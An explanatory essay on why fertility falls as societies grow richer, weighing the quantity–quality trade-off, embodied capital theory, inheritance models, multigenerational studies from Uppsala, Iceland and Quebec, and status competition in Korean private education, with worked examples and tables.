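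Becker and H. G. Lewis added a complication in 1973, which Lam (2003) explains in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*. Giving every child another year of school costs more in a large family, and having another child costs more if every child stays at school for longer. When a couple decide on more schooling, an additional child therefore becomes more expensive. If they then have fewer children, an extra year of school for all of them costs less, which encourages the couple to buy still more schooling. A modest initial change can thus produce a large fall in births.

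### A worked example

Suppose parents with income Y have n children. Each child has a fixed cost of 1, and the parents spend a further q on each, so n = Y/(1 + q). They want to maximise n × q^b, where b, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly spending improves a child's prospects. If b is close to 0, raising q achieves very little, while if b is close to 1, doubling q nearly doubles the child's prospects.

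Substituting for n gives Y × q^b/(1 + q). This is largest where b/q = 1/(1 + q), so q = b/(1 − b) and n = Y(1 − b). A fractional n can be read as an average over many couples.

| Income (Y) | Return on spending (b) | Spending per child (q) | Children (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 9 | 2 |

Raising the return from 0.5 to 0.8 at the same income cuts the family from 6 children to 2.4. If income then rises from 12 to 20 while the return stays at 0.8, the number of children increases to 4. In this model, a higher income always increases n if the return stays the same. The richest couple in the table have the fewest children only because spending on their children has a higher return.

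Using models in which parents also spend money on themselves, Jones and colleagues likewise find that letting parents choose quality does not, by itself, make richer parents have fewer children. Assuming that children take up parents' time does little to change this. Suppose each child takes a twelfth of a parent's working time, so that the fixed cost is 1 for a parent with an income of 12 and 1.67 for a parent with an income of 20. With b at 0.5, both have six children, because a higher wage raises the cost of a child in proportion to the parent's income.

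Jones and colleagues find several assumptions under which richer parents have fewer children. One is that the same spending on schooling achieves more in high-earning families, as in the last row of the table. Another is that every child starts with some quality that the parents don't have to pay for, such as native ability or a free school place. If this is worth 0.25 in the time-cost example, the poorer parent has 8 children and the richer one about 7.1, because free schooling replaces a larger share of what poorer parents would have spent.

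In the United States, the relationship between income and fertility that these models have to explain was strong. Jones and colleagues report that, among women born between 1826 and 1960, a 10% higher income typically went with about 3% fewer children. They inferred income from the husband's occupation, which partly reflects his schooling. This may be why higher income went with fewer children even in the latest cohorts, unlike in the NLSY79 results for white and Hispanic men.

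### Why learning began to pay more

The model does not explain why b should rise. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan offers an explanation that starts with foragers. He treats strength, health, skill and knowledge as embodied capital, a stock in which parents and individuals invest.

Humans evolved to live on foods that are nutritious but hard to get. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) compares hunter-gatherers with chimpanzees, which can feed themselves from about age six. Hunter-gatherer children eat more than they produce until late adolescence or early adulthood, and their parents and grandparents provide the rest. Adults do not reach their peak at getting the most difficult foods until their mid-thirties.

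How long it is worth supporting a child who is still learning to get food depends on which foods are available locally. Children can gather fruit and shellfish early because this takes little skill, whereas learning to hunt brings in almost nothing at first and a great deal later. Kaplan and colleagues argue that selection gave people a psychology that responds to such differences, so that they invest more in children where learning yields more food. Research among two African foraging peoples, the !Kung and the Hadza, is consistent with this. Children in the two groups bring in different amounts of food because gathering nearby is not equally easy or dangerous for both.

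According to this theory, people in wage economies have the same psychology as before, but investing in a child brings far higher returns than it used to. In 1958, American men with graduate education earned about 2.3 times as much as men with only elementary schooling, and by 1990 they earned more than 3.5 times as much. Longer lives also gave people more years to recover the cost of their education.

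The theory also explains why the rich were the first to have fewer children. They lost fewer infants, and educated parents could teach their children more effectively, so the children gained more from each year of schooling. These parents were like the couple with an income of 20 and a b of 0.9. As clean water and public schools reached poorer families, the return on investing in their children rose too, and fertility converged across classes.

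Public schooling complicates this explanation because it could either lower or raise fertility. Kaplan and colleagues think that better schools increased the return on parents' own investment in their children. In the version of the model by Jones and colleagues that includes free schooling, more state schooling leads to more births at any given wage because it saves parents money. The timing is also a problem, because American fertility fell below replacement by the mid-1970s, but the earnings gap between more and less educated women widened mainly in the 1980s. For that gap to explain the decline, couples would have had to respond to the older, smaller gap or foresee the larger one.

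### Food feeds back into births, and money does not

Nearly all of a forager's wealth is energy stored in the body, and that energy affects how often a woman gives birth. Breastfeeding suppresses ovulation, so a child who needs nursing for longer delays the next pregnancy. A woman also conceives more readily when she eats well and works less hard. A family that obtained more food would therefore tend to have more children without anyone deciding how many to have.

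This mechanism still operates among the Tsimane, forager-farmers of lowland Bolivia, whose women average almost nine births. Kaplan, Hooper and colleagues followed them from 2002 to 2010 in *The Causal Relationship between Fertility and Infant Mortality*. At any given time, mothers with a body mass index above 20.5 were about 40% more likely to give birth again than thinner mothers. Mothers who had stopped nursing because their last infant had died were almost three times as likely to give birth again.

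Once a woman is well fed, more money does not make her more fecund, and paying school fees does not suppress ovulation as nursing does. A couple who decide to spend their money on two children remain physically able to have eight, so they must use contraception or abstinence to stop at two. No biological mechanism ensures that they will ever use the money they save to have more children.

But cattle and land are also held outside the body, and richer herders and landowners generally had more children than poorer ones. So storable wealth alone can't have broken the link between wealth and fertility. People also needed something to spend it on that seemed better than another child.

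### What falling child mortality can and cannot do

When fewer children die, parents need fewer births to have the same number of surviving children. Better survival also makes spending on a child less risky, and it raises the expected cost of each birth because more children live long enough to need food and schooling. All three effects should reduce births.

However, lower mortality also makes surviving children cheaper. Suppose half of all children die and each birth costs the same whether or not the child lives. If every child then survives, a surviving child costs half as much as before. Parents will have fewer births only if they want fewer than twice as many survivors as before. *The Impact of Infant and Child Mortality Risk on Fertility* states the general condition that births fall only if the demand for children is not very sensitive to their price. Even where births fall, the number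 of children who grow up may stay the same or rise.

The effect can be weak, as it has been among the Tsimane of Bolivia. Their infant mortality has fallen to roughly 4–6%, about the same as in the country as a whole. Yet their total fertility rate hardly changed between 1975 and 2009, while Bolivia's fell from 6.6 to 3.5. Tsimane women who had more contact with the outside economy had children more slowly. Mothers who spoke fluent Spanish were about 40% less likely to have another child at any given time than those who spoke none. Girls with at least four years of school started having children later, though early motherhood may also have ended some girls' schooling.

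### Herds for sons

When parents pass on property, each additional heir reduces the others' shares. Ruth Mace, an anthropologist at University College London, modelled this for the Gabbra, East African herders whose sons need animals to marry. Her model appears in Cronk, Chagnon and Irons's *Adaptation and Human Behavior* (2000).

In a model of herding families, a couple try to have as many grandchildren as possible. Every two years for up to thirty years, they decide whether to have another baby, based on the size of their herd and how many living sons they have. Children and droughts both shrink the herd, and any family member may die. Forty years after the wedding, the parents choose how many sons will share the animals.

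Mace solved the model backwards. She first guessed how many children a newly married man could expect with a herd of each size, and used that guess to find the best way to divide every possible herd. From this she worked out the best decision about a final baby, then about the one before it, and so on back to the wedding. That gave a better estimate of what a herd is worth to a newly married man. She replaced the original guess with this estimate and repeated the process until the answers stopped changing.

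She then altered one condition at a time. Halving the frequency of drought produced larger families and slightly smaller inheritances. Cutting mortality to a tenth of its original level reduced births but hardly changed the number of sons who grew up. Doubling the cost of raising a child was the only change that produced something like the demographic transition. Most families had two sons, each son received more animals, and the average household was richer. Simple and elaborate models both produce this result. In the worked example, doubling the fixed cost halves the number of children and doubles the spending on each.

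In Mace's model, wealthier couples still have more children than poorer couples under the same conditions. She suggests that wealth and number of children become negatively related across a society when its groups face different costs of raising children. The group with more expensive children will have smaller families and more wealth, so pooling the groups will mislead, as it did for the invented Countries A and B.

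The model does not explain why children became expensive. Mace links the rise in cost to schooling but does not explain why parents feel they must pay for it. She also assumes that larger inheritances still bring more grandchildren. Whether having a small family leads to more grandchildren today is a separate question.

In *When not to have another baby* (2014), Mace reviews two field tests of the inheritance model. In rural Ethiopia, people with private land to pass on were more likely to use contraception, as the model predicts. In Bangladesh, heritable wealth also helped to predict contraceptive use, but measures of outside cultural influence did not. Mace cautions that those measures, which included radio listening, were loose, so the Bangladeshi result is stronger evidence for the inheritance model than against imitation.

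### What a mother gives up

The opportunity cost of a mother's time is the value of what she could have done instead of looking after a child. This cost is often small on a farm, since she can work with children nearby and they soon help. Heckman's (2021) lecture notes on Becker's theory give this as a reason why country people had larger families than townspeople despite lower incomes. A mother who would otherwise work in an office or a factory loses her wage when she stays at home, so rising wages for women could lower fertility even if parents spend no more on each child's education.

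Lam tested this against the quantity–quality explanation using surveys from Brazil in 1984 and of black South Africans from 1995 to 1998, both of which included many women at every level of schooling. Brazilian women with eight years of school had over three fewer births than those with none, and South African women had about 0.75 fewer. Employed women with eight years of school earned roughly three times as much as employed women with none, but women with eight years were no more likely to have a job. In both countries, only about a third of married women with eight years of schooling or less were employed.

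Children of more educated mothers stayed in school longer. At age 15, Brazilian children whose mothers had twelve years of schooling were about four grades ahead of those whose mothers had none. Lam concludes that education lowered fertility mainly by making mothers better at raising educated children, which made having fewer, better-educated children more appealing than having a larger family.

The flat employment rates are good evidence against lost wages as the main cause, at least over the first eight years of schooling. They are weaker evidence for Lam's alternative, because schooling may also delay marriage or teach women about contraception, and educated mothers might have better-educated children regardless of family size.

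Lam acknowledges that the economic theory rules out only one outcome, a fall in both the number and the quality of children when income or schooling rises. He writes that economists could easily explain it if Italian women had six children each. He adds that evolutionary versions that appeal to preferences formed in an ancient environment are just as flexible.

### Delay in the United States

Education can also reduce fertility by delaying parenthood. Kaplan and colleagues propose that most educated Americans want two children but start so late that some never have two. People who expect to invest heavily in their children also have more to lose from divorce, so they may take longer to choose a partner.

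The data come from a national survey of 13,007 people and interviews with men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. In the survey, women aged 35 to 44 averaged 2.77 children if they had not finished high school, 2.22 with a high school diploma, 1.95 with a bachelor's degree and 1.43 with a graduate degree. The averages for men of the same age ranged from 2.6 to 1.5.

Delay accounted for much of the difference. Among women born after 1942, those with graduate or professional degrees married six years later than high school dropouts, and then waited four and a half years longer to have a child. Only 5% of women who had married or moved in with a partner before the age of 25 were childless, compared with 88% of those who did so after 40. In Albuquerque, each additional year of a wife's schooling reduced a couple's chance of a first birth in a given year by about 5%, even after accounting for her age.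 Her schooling affected the chance of a third birth only through her age.

These results fit the theory, but they would also fit simpler ones. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that fear of divorce makes people more selective, and that they ran some of the analyses before forming the hypotheses. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder also cite a year-by-year study that found that, in at least one modern population, having children held back women's education more than education held back childbearing.

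Another claim of the theory was that below-replacement fertility occurs mainly among the most educated. The recent Dutch decline in fertility was steepest among people with low incomes, which does not fit that pattern if income is a reasonable proxy for education.

The trade-off between quantity and quality can explain why couples stop at two children, but not why some people have none, because childless people have no child to spend on. To explain childlessness, Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest looking at how delaying parenthood affects a person's own career and income, or at how long people search for a partner. This gap matters because income is now closely linked to who becomes a parent.

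### Do siblings really cost one another anything?

All these theories assume that a child with more siblings does worse. This is surprisingly hard to show in the high-mortality populations that anthropologists study.

Babies born soon after an older sibling die more often. Among the Tsimane, a gap of less than two years raised the risk of death about fourfold, though only in remote villages without medical care. But studies of hunter-gatherers have not found lower child survival in larger families overall. Studies of farming populations have, but the difference is almost always too small for parents to end up with more surviving children by having fewer births. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found only one study in which the women with the most births had fewer surviving children than women with somewhat fewer births.

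In such places, having more siblings has mixed effects on children's health and schooling, and in some rural areas children with more siblings get more education. Children on farms help produce what they eat, and grandparents share the work of raising them. Among the !Kung, adults from larger families had more children themselves, perhaps because brothers and sisters shared food and childcare.

Where there is property to divide, having more siblings clearly reduces the number of children a person has. A land reform in Ethiopia provided a natural experiment. Among men who inherited their land, those with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children, but the number of siblings made little difference where the government had redistributed the land. Even so, parents with property usually favoured one heir rather than having fewer children. If limiting births to advance each child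 is mainly a modern habit, it cannot simply continue an ancestral strategy, as embodied capital theory suggests it does.

Mace reports that in modern Britain, where school and health care are free, children with many siblings get much less of their parents' time, are shorter and do worse in exams. In Albuquerque, each additional full sibling reduced a father's odds of helping to pay for a child's college by about a fifth, and the amount he gave by about a tenth. The number of full siblings did not affect whether the child went to college.

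Comparisons between families can mislead in either direction. Wealthy parents can afford both more children and more spending on each, which hides the harm of having more siblings. Parents who care most about education may choose small families, which exaggerates that harm. Studying twin births helps with this problem because twins give some parents a child they had not planned. Jones and colleagues report that twin studies find clearer harm to children's education or other outcomes in India and rural China than in Norway and Israel. They suggest that good public schools may protect children in rich countries.

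Mace, however, cites evidence that siblings compete more in wealthy households and societies. The two findings are compatible if siblings reduce one another's prospects most where schooling greatly increases earnings and parents have to fund it themselves. Those conditions hold in much of the world in the middle of the transition, when the theory most depends on siblings having this effect. They do not fit Norway well, although families there are also small. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude that modern parents act on a perceived trade-off and behave as if investing ever more in each child will bring further benefits.

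## Do smaller families leave more descendants in the long run?

Parents who stop at two children and spend heavily on both might still have more descendants in the long run. If the children's advantages eventually lead to larger families, or help the family line survive a famine or an epidemic, low fertility is adaptive after all, and Vining counted descendants too early to see the benefit.

Collins points out in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness* that the quantity–quality trade-off is two trade-offs. A child with many siblings may end up with less education and money, and may also have fewer children. Evidence of the first effect is not evidence of the second. Having a small family raises fitness only if the extra investment in each child leads to more children in a later generation.

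The benefit of having fewer children also has to be large. If a couple have four children who each have two, they have eight grandchildren. A couple with two children will match them only if those children average four each. The smaller family could also catch up more slowly, over several generations. If its descendants average about 2.5 children each for three generations, while the other family's average two, both couples end up with about 32 great-great-grandchildren. But a line cannot catch up by having small families in every generation. Where many children die, better survival could make up some of the difference. In rich countries nearly all children survive, so the smaller family's descendants would have to make up almost all of it by having more children.

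### Models in which fewer children win

In 1990, the anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled what happens when children inherit wealth. A parent's choice between more heirs and richer heirs then affects every later generation, so the strategy that produces the most children or grandchildren may not leave the most descendants in the long run.

Suppose poor people leave an average of 0.8 adult children each, counting only one parent per child to keep the arithmetic simple. One rich person has three children, who split the inheritance and all end up poor. Other rich people average 1.2 children, who stay rich and also average 1.2 children.

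| Generation | Descendants through three poor heirs | Descendants through 1.2 rich heirs |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Grandchildren | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Great-grandchildren | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Great-great-grandchildren | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| One generation later | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The larger family has more descendants for the first three generations and fewer from then on. This reversal happens only if heirs keep the wealth and rich lines keep growing faster than poor ones. The argument therefore still depends on a positive link between wealth and fertility, but in later generations.

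Inherited rank does lead to more descendants in the long run among spotted hyenas. According to *The legacy of privilege*, high-ranking mothers' descendants increase more along the maternal line, where rank passes from mother to daughter, than along the paternal line.

In 1999, Boone and Kessler proposed a different way that smaller families could leave more descendants. High-status families may have first claim on food and shelter in a crisis, so a line that gives up some births to gain status may lose fewer members. For example, suppose that ordinary lines double in each generation and high-status lines grow by half, until a crisis kills 90% of ordinary people and 50% of high-status people. If the crisis comes after five generations, each ordinary founder has 3.2 descendants left and each high-status founder has 3.8. If it comes after ten, the figures are about 102 and 29. The smaller families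 therefore come out ahead only if crises are frequent, deadly and much less severe for high-status people.

Hill and Reeve (2005), in *Low fertility in humans as the evolutionary outcome of snowballing resource games*, observed that earlier attempts to model selection for lower fertility among the rich had all predicted the opposite. They used game theory to find the evolutionarily stable balance between investing in offspring and generating resources, one that no alternative can beat once everyone has adopted it. Their key assumption is that a lineage's survival depends strongly on how much it accumulates over the long term. Fertility should then be lower where resources are more plentiful, and where further accumulation would sharply raise the lineage's chance of survival.

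Hill and Reeve offered this as a general explanation of why richer populations, and richer people within a population, have fewer children. The pattern within populations is less general than they supposed, since Swedish men with higher lifetime incomes have more children.

*Modeling Social Status and Fertility Decisions Under Differential Mortality* (Orlov, Rovenskaya and colleagues, 2020) models dynasties in which each generation chooses between status and fertility. It identifies conditions in which having fewer children of higher status raises long-term fitness. In some cases, though, a slight change in the environment changes which strategy is best. It is therefore much easier to show that low fertility could be adaptive than that it is adaptive in a particular country.

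### From Albuquerque to Uppsala

In 1995, Kaplan, Lancaster and their colleagues tested whether smaller families leave more descendants in the long run, using data on about 7,000 men in Albuquerque. Men with families of moderate size did not have the most grandchildren, as would be expected if low fertility maximised fitness. Children from larger families got less education and earned less, but this did not reduce their own fertility enough to offset their greater number. Kaplan and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that modern fertility does not maximise fitness.

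That test covered only men, and its data went no further than their grandchildren. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, also considered its sample opportunistic and possibly biased. They had much better records, covering babies born alive at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. The hospital delivered about three-quarters of the city's babies and half of those in the surrounding countryside. After excluding people who emigrated permanently before age 60 and the few they could not trace, they had 13,672 people. Swedish registers let them follow 96% of the cohort, along with all their registered descendants, until the end of 2009.

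Goodman and colleagues asked how the size of the family these people grew up in affected them and their descendants. Separately, they asked how the number of children these people had themselves affected the number of later descendants.

Growing up in a small family brought social advantages. About 15% of people from families with one or two children went to university, compared with 10% of those from families with five or six. After adjustment for the parents' social position and the circumstances of the birth, people from families with seven or more children had school marks a third of a standard deviation lower than people from families with one or two. Their adult incomes were also lower. Having few siblings helped most in high-status families, possibly because the state paid for everyone's basic schooling, while only richer parents could buy extras such as private tuition, which children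 in large families had to share.

These advantages lasted for generations but faded. The grandchildren of people from the largest families still had school marks a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the grandchildren of people from the smallest. The original family size accounted for 2.0% of the variation in university entry among the people born in Uppsala, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

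The social advantages of small families did not lead to more descendants. Children in large families were more likely to die young, but starting from a small family did not improve survival, marriage rates or fertility in later generations. High-status parents had more grandchildren, mainly because their sons were less often childless, but this effect disappeared in the next generation.

The second comparison tests more directly whether an intermediate family size is best. The people born in Uppsala averaged 1.7 children, or 2.3 among those who had any. The number of grandchildren rose with the number of children in almost a straight line, without flattening even among the largest families, for people from both high-status and low-status homes. If large families were at a disadvantage later, the number of grandchildren would have levelled off or fallen as family size increased. The number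 of children that would have maximised long-run fitness was therefore far above the number that most people had.

Healthier or richer couples may have had more children, though, which could hide some of the disadvantage of a large family. Only an experiment like Lack's with birds could rule this out completely. Still, the hidden disadvantage would have to be enormous for two children to leave as many descendants as four.

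### Estimating fitness from living descendants

In 2009, most of the Uppsala cohort's great-grandchildren were still children, and some had not been born. A simple count of descendants that year would give the same weight to a 70-year-old daughter, who will have no more children, and a ten-year-old great-granddaughter, who may have several.

Goodman and colleagues therefore estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, using Swedish birth and death rates for 2009 that depended on a person's age, sex and existing number of children. For example, the age group that turned 39 in 2009 included 8,701 childless women, who had about 624 first births that year. A childless woman of 39 thus had about a 7.2% chance of giving birth in the next year, and a 99.93% chance of surviving the year. Repeating the calculation for each later year, with and without a birth in the intervening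 years, gives her expected number of future children.

They then multiplied each descendant's expected number by that person's genetic relatedness to the original cohort member. Relatedness is a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild, an eighth for a great-grandchild and a sixteenth for a great-great-grandchild. The sum over all living descendants was the cohort member's estimated fitness.

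Suppose a woman born in 1920 has children who are past childbearing, four grandchildren who can each expect 0.1 more children, and six great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.8. Her estimated fitness is (4 × 0.1 × 0.25) + (6 × 1.8 × 0.125), or 1.45. Nearly all of it comes from great-grandchildren who have not yet started families.

Across the cohort, number of children correlated with estimated fitness at 0.84, accounting for 71% of its variation. The correlation was higher for number of grandchildren, at 0.97. It was lower for number of great-grandchildren, at 0.73, because that generation was incomplete. Goodman and colleagues recommend counting the youngest completed generation, but conclude that number of children is usually an adequate substitute.

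Some of that correlation is automatic, since anyone without children scores zero on both measures. The estimate also assigns the same future fertility to rich and poor descendants of the same age, sex and number of children. It therefore includes any effect of wealth on births up to 2009 but misses any effect on later births. The straight line for grandchildren is better evidence because nearly all of them had already been born, so it doesn't depend on a forecast.

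Grandchildren are also an imperfect measure, because a woman's number of grandchildren depends partly on her children's characteristics, which some biologists object to counting towards her own fitness. *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing*, a study of a historical population, therefore measures selection using both children and grandchildren.

Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023), in *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, estimated the genetic contributions of 2,230 people from two Swiss populations about ten generations after their birth. By then the expected contributions had settled, so later generations would hardly change them. The number of children people had still influenced their contributions.

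### Where large families paid a price

Evidence from Iceland partly conflicts with the Uppsala findings, because Icelanders from larger families had fewer children. Lynch (2016), in *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, used a national genealogy to study 167,280 people born between 1700 and 1919, before Iceland's demographic transition. On average, each additional full sibling was associated with 0.07 fewer children and a lifespan about nine months shorter.

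That disadvantage was too small to make small families the better strategy. Multiplying Lynch's averages by the number of children in the family gives the approximate number of grandchildren.

| Children in the family | Average number of children each had | Grandchildren |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 2.38 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 2.33 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 21.1 |

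Parents of two children would have needed five grandchildren from each child to match the ten grandchildren of parents of four, but each child had about half that many. Later children added fewer grandchildren, with the ninth and tenth together adding only about 2.5. Still, the number of grandchildren kept rising with family size throughout the table.

The figure of 0.07 may not measure the effect of siblings themselves. Parents who lost children may have had more to replace them, which would shorten average lives in large families even if siblings did one another no harm. Lynch doubts that this explains the pattern, partly because allowing for the intervals between births did not weaken the resemblance between siblings. The genealogy also has no information on wealth, so if richer parents had larger families, the figure could understate the harm.

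Parents affected how many children their offspring had. In *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland*, Lynch and Lynch (2017) found that siblings tended to have families of similar size, whatever decade they were born in. But people's family sizes were almost unrelated to those of their parents. Small families therefore did not make up for their size in the next generation, which would have required people from small families to have many more children than people from large ones.

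The best evidence for an intermediate optimum comes from Quebec. Galor and Klemp (2019), in *Human genealogy reveals a selective advantage to moderate fecundity*, studied nearly half a million people who lived there between 1608 and 1800. Fecundity means the biological capacity to have children. More fecund people had more children, but people with moderate fecundity, somewhat below the population average, had the most descendants after several generations. Children of less fecund parents were more likely to marry and to be literate, and Galor and Klemp argue that this raised each child's reproductive success.

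The Quebec result is a counterexample to the straight-line relationship in Uppsala, but it does not imply that two-child families would have done best. Quebec's settlers had no modern contraception, so even a couple of moderate fecundity could have many children. Their children's marriage and survival were also far from certain, so parents could improve the chances of both. Neither condition holds for a modern couple who choose to stop at two.

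Labuda, Harding and colleagues (2022), in *The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome*, followed Quebec families for longer, to people who married between 1931 and 1960. They traced lines from mother to daughter and from father to son, and counted children who married in Quebec rather than all births. Immigrant groups that averaged more married children also had more surviving lines centuries later, and this average accounted for about 90% of the variation between groups. An immigrant with only one married child of the relevant sex had roughly a 30% chance of a surviving line.

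The two Quebec results are compatible. Counting only married children excludes those who died young or never married, and some of the disadvantage of high fecundity would appear in that group. Labuda and colleagues also compared people who arrived at different times. Early settlers had more room to expand. Many later immigrants left Quebec, so their lines disappeared from its records without necessarily dying out. Among people born in Quebec, the relation between family size and surviving lines was weaker and had reversed by the end of the nineteenth century. The lasting success of the early families is thus partly due to arriving first.

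### Could the payoff still come?

Four generations is a short time in evolution, and the Uppsala records end before the youngest generation had finished having children. A small reproductive advantage that lasted long enough could still make up for a large initial deficit. But the social advantage of a small family generally weakened with each generation, so if it did not lead to more births when it was strongest, it is unlikely to do so later.

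The Uppsala records also cover only a single starting cohort in one part of Sweden. Goodman and colleagues expect the social benefits of small families to be larger in countries with less generous welfare states and more inequality. The reproductive benefits would not necessarily be larger too. The Albuquerque study found none in the United States, and Goodman and colleagues cite a study of American military personnel and German physicians with a similar result. All of these populations are Western, so comparable records from the low-fertility societies of East Asia would be a valuable test.

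Differences in the age of parenthood can also distort the comparison. In Uppsala, people from high-status homes had their first child at 27.2 on average, compared with 25.8 for people from low-status homes, and their children and grandchildren also started later. By 2009, high-status lines had fewer great-grandchildren than low-status lines with the same number of children in the first generation, mostly because of these later births.

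Having children early helps a family line if the population is growing, but not if it is shrinking. Suppose one line has a generation every 25 years and another has one every 30. If both grow by 20% per generation, after 150 years the faster line is about three times its original size and the slower one about two and a half times. If both shrink by 20% per generation, the faster line falls to 26% of its original size and the slower one to 33%. Late parenthood can therefore slow a line's decline in a country with fertility below replacement, provided it doesn't also reduce the number of children, which it often does in rich countries.

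The Uppsala families also did not live through a disaster that killed a large share of Sweden's population, so their history cannot directly test Boone and Kessler's argument. Iceland's history gives some idea of the scale required. A smallpox epidemic killed an estimated 26% of Icelanders between 1707 and 1709, and about a quarter died after the Laki volcano erupted in 1783. If a small elite had escaped the smallpox epidemic without any deaths, it would have grown by about 35% relative to everyone else. Having three surviving children instead of two gives a family a 50% advantage in one generation, so even an epidemic of that size in every generation would not make up the difference.

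Disasters can also favour large families, because having more children in unpredictable conditions raises the chance that at least one survives. Lynch suggests that Icelanders responded to disasters by having more children and investing less in each. For disasters to leave smaller families with more descendants in the long run, they would have to be much deadlier than Iceland's, and high status would have to protect people without depending on a large family's support.

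## How do status competition and imitation lower fertility?

In the Uppsala records, small families left fewer descendants, but their children did better at school and earned more. Parents who want those advantages for their children have to watch what other parents do, because success at school or in the job market partly means outperforming others. Parents also learn from other people how many children to want and what a child needs. Competition and imitation both make a family's choices depend on its neighbours', and simple models of the quantity–quality trade-off leave this out.

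### When the prize is rank

Being able to read is useful to a child however many other children can read, but only a tenth of the class can be in the top tenth. If one family hires a tutor, its child may move up. If every family hires an equally good tutor, the children may learn more, but their ranks stay the same. If one family then dismisses its tutor, its child falls behind.

In the earlier example, parents with an income of 12 pay a fixed cost of 1 for each child. If they spend an extra 1 on each, they can have six children. If every family raises that extra spending to 3 to keep up with the others, each can afford only three children, and none of the children gains rank.

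*Status Competition, Inequality, and Fertility* (Shenk, Kaplan and Hooper 2016) models how status competition affects parental investment. Parents in the model can invest in a child's embodied capital and social status. Each family's best choice depends on social conditions, which depend on what all the families choose. Under conditions like those in societies going through the demographic transition, parents in the model invest more in both, and fertility falls substantially. It falls most when inequality is high and competition for status is intense.

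Inequality plausibly has this effect because it widens the gap between the lives of people who win good positions and those who don't, which makes it worth spending more to win one. Paul Hooper, an anthropologist and one of the model's three authors, told Emory University (2016) that fertility has fallen most in places with intense competition for jobs and an overwhelming variety of goods that signal status. The model shows that competition could lower fertility, but not how much of any real decline it caused. Inequality also doesn't explain some recent declines well. Sweden has more equal incomes than most countries, yet its fertility has fallen steeply since 2010.

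*Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility* (Mahler, Tertilt and Yum, 2025) presents a simpler model of this feedback. Identical parents divide their time between paid work, a minimum amount of care for each child, and extra time spent on each child's education. They value their own consumption, the number of children they have, and how far each child's skill exceeds a fraction k of the average child's skill. If k is 0, they ignore other people's children.

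Because the parents are identical, every child ends up exactly average. If all of a child's skill comes from the extra time, the number of children is

n = (w − s/(1 − k)) / (t × (1 + w)),

where w is the weight parents put on number of children, s is the weight they put on skill, and t is the minimum share of a parent's time that each child takes. The table shows the results when w is 1 and t is 0.1.

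| Weight on skill (s) | Strength of comparison (k) | Extra time per child | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.5% | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 6.7% | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 6.7% | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 40% | 1 |

In all four cases, parents devote half of their time to their children, but they have fewer children as the extra time per child rises. Doubling the weight parents place on skill reduces the family by one child if they ignore other people's children, and by two if they compare their own children with them. Comparison has this added effect because each family's extra teaching raises the average, which gives every family a reason to teach more. Competition can therefore amplify a decline that began for some other reason, such as a rise in what schooling pays.

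This result depends on how parents make the comparison. The model subtracts part of the average from a child's skill, which makes each additional bit of skill more valuable when other children improve. If parents instead cared about the ratio of their child's skill to the average, in the same logarithmic form that Mahler and colleagues use, an improvement in other children would make them less happy but would not change what they spend, and comparison would not affect family size. Some parents might even respond to a high standard by giving up. The effect on fertility therefore depends on how real parents react when their neighbours spend more or less.

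### Private lessons in South Korea

South Korea is a good place to study how status competition affects fertility, because about three-quarters of its schoolchildren take private lessons. Many teenagers go to cram schools called hagwons, sometimes until midnight. Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2023) calculated in *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* that families spend an average of 9.2% of their income on each child's education, even though most children attend public schools. The poorest fifth of families spend the largest share, 11.2% of their income per child, compared with 6.9% for the richest fifth.

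If rich and poor families in the same region both spend a lot, they may be reacting to each other or to the same local exams. To separate these possibilities, Kim and colleagues used hagwon curfews. In different years, several provinces made hagwons close at 10 or 11 p.m. instead of midnight. The curfews had little direct effect on poorer families, whose children rarely attended so late. In the main estimate, a 10 p.m. curfew reduced private education spending among the richest 15% of families by about 14%.

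When the richest 15% spent 10% less on private education, families with below-median incomes also reduced the share of their household spending that went to it, by about half a percentage point from an average of around 6%.

When Kim and colleagues allowed for nationwide changes in each year, that estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer distinguishable from zero. The study may have had too few provinces and years to measure the effect precisely. But a nationwide move away from private lessons in the same period could also have produced some of the pattern.

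Kim and colleagues then built a detailed model of Korean families. Parents in the model choose to have zero to three children, learn how able those children are, and decide how much to spend on them. They compare their children with the average among the most skilled 15%. Kim and colleagues set the strength of this comparison so that the model would roughly reproduce both the curfew result and the rate of childlessness among the poorest couples. The model produced an average of 1.92 children, close to the real average of 1.91 for women born between 1970 and 1975.

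Without the comparison, the average number of children rose to 2.45, an increase of 28%. Spending on education in the poorest fifth fell from 13.6% of income per child to 5.0%, and childlessness in that group fell from 5.2% to 0.2%. Richer families changed less.

Removing the comparison from the model also reversed the wealth–fertility gradient. In reality, Korean couples in the poorest fifth had 1.80 children and those in the richest fifth had 2.03, but without comparison, poorer couples in the model had more children than richer ones. Competition might therefore help explain why people with higher incomes have more children in some rich countries, since keeping up with a standard set by the rich costs poor families a larger share of what they have. It is unlikely to be the main reason everywhere, because Swedish men show the same gradient even though the state pays for most of their children's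 schooling.

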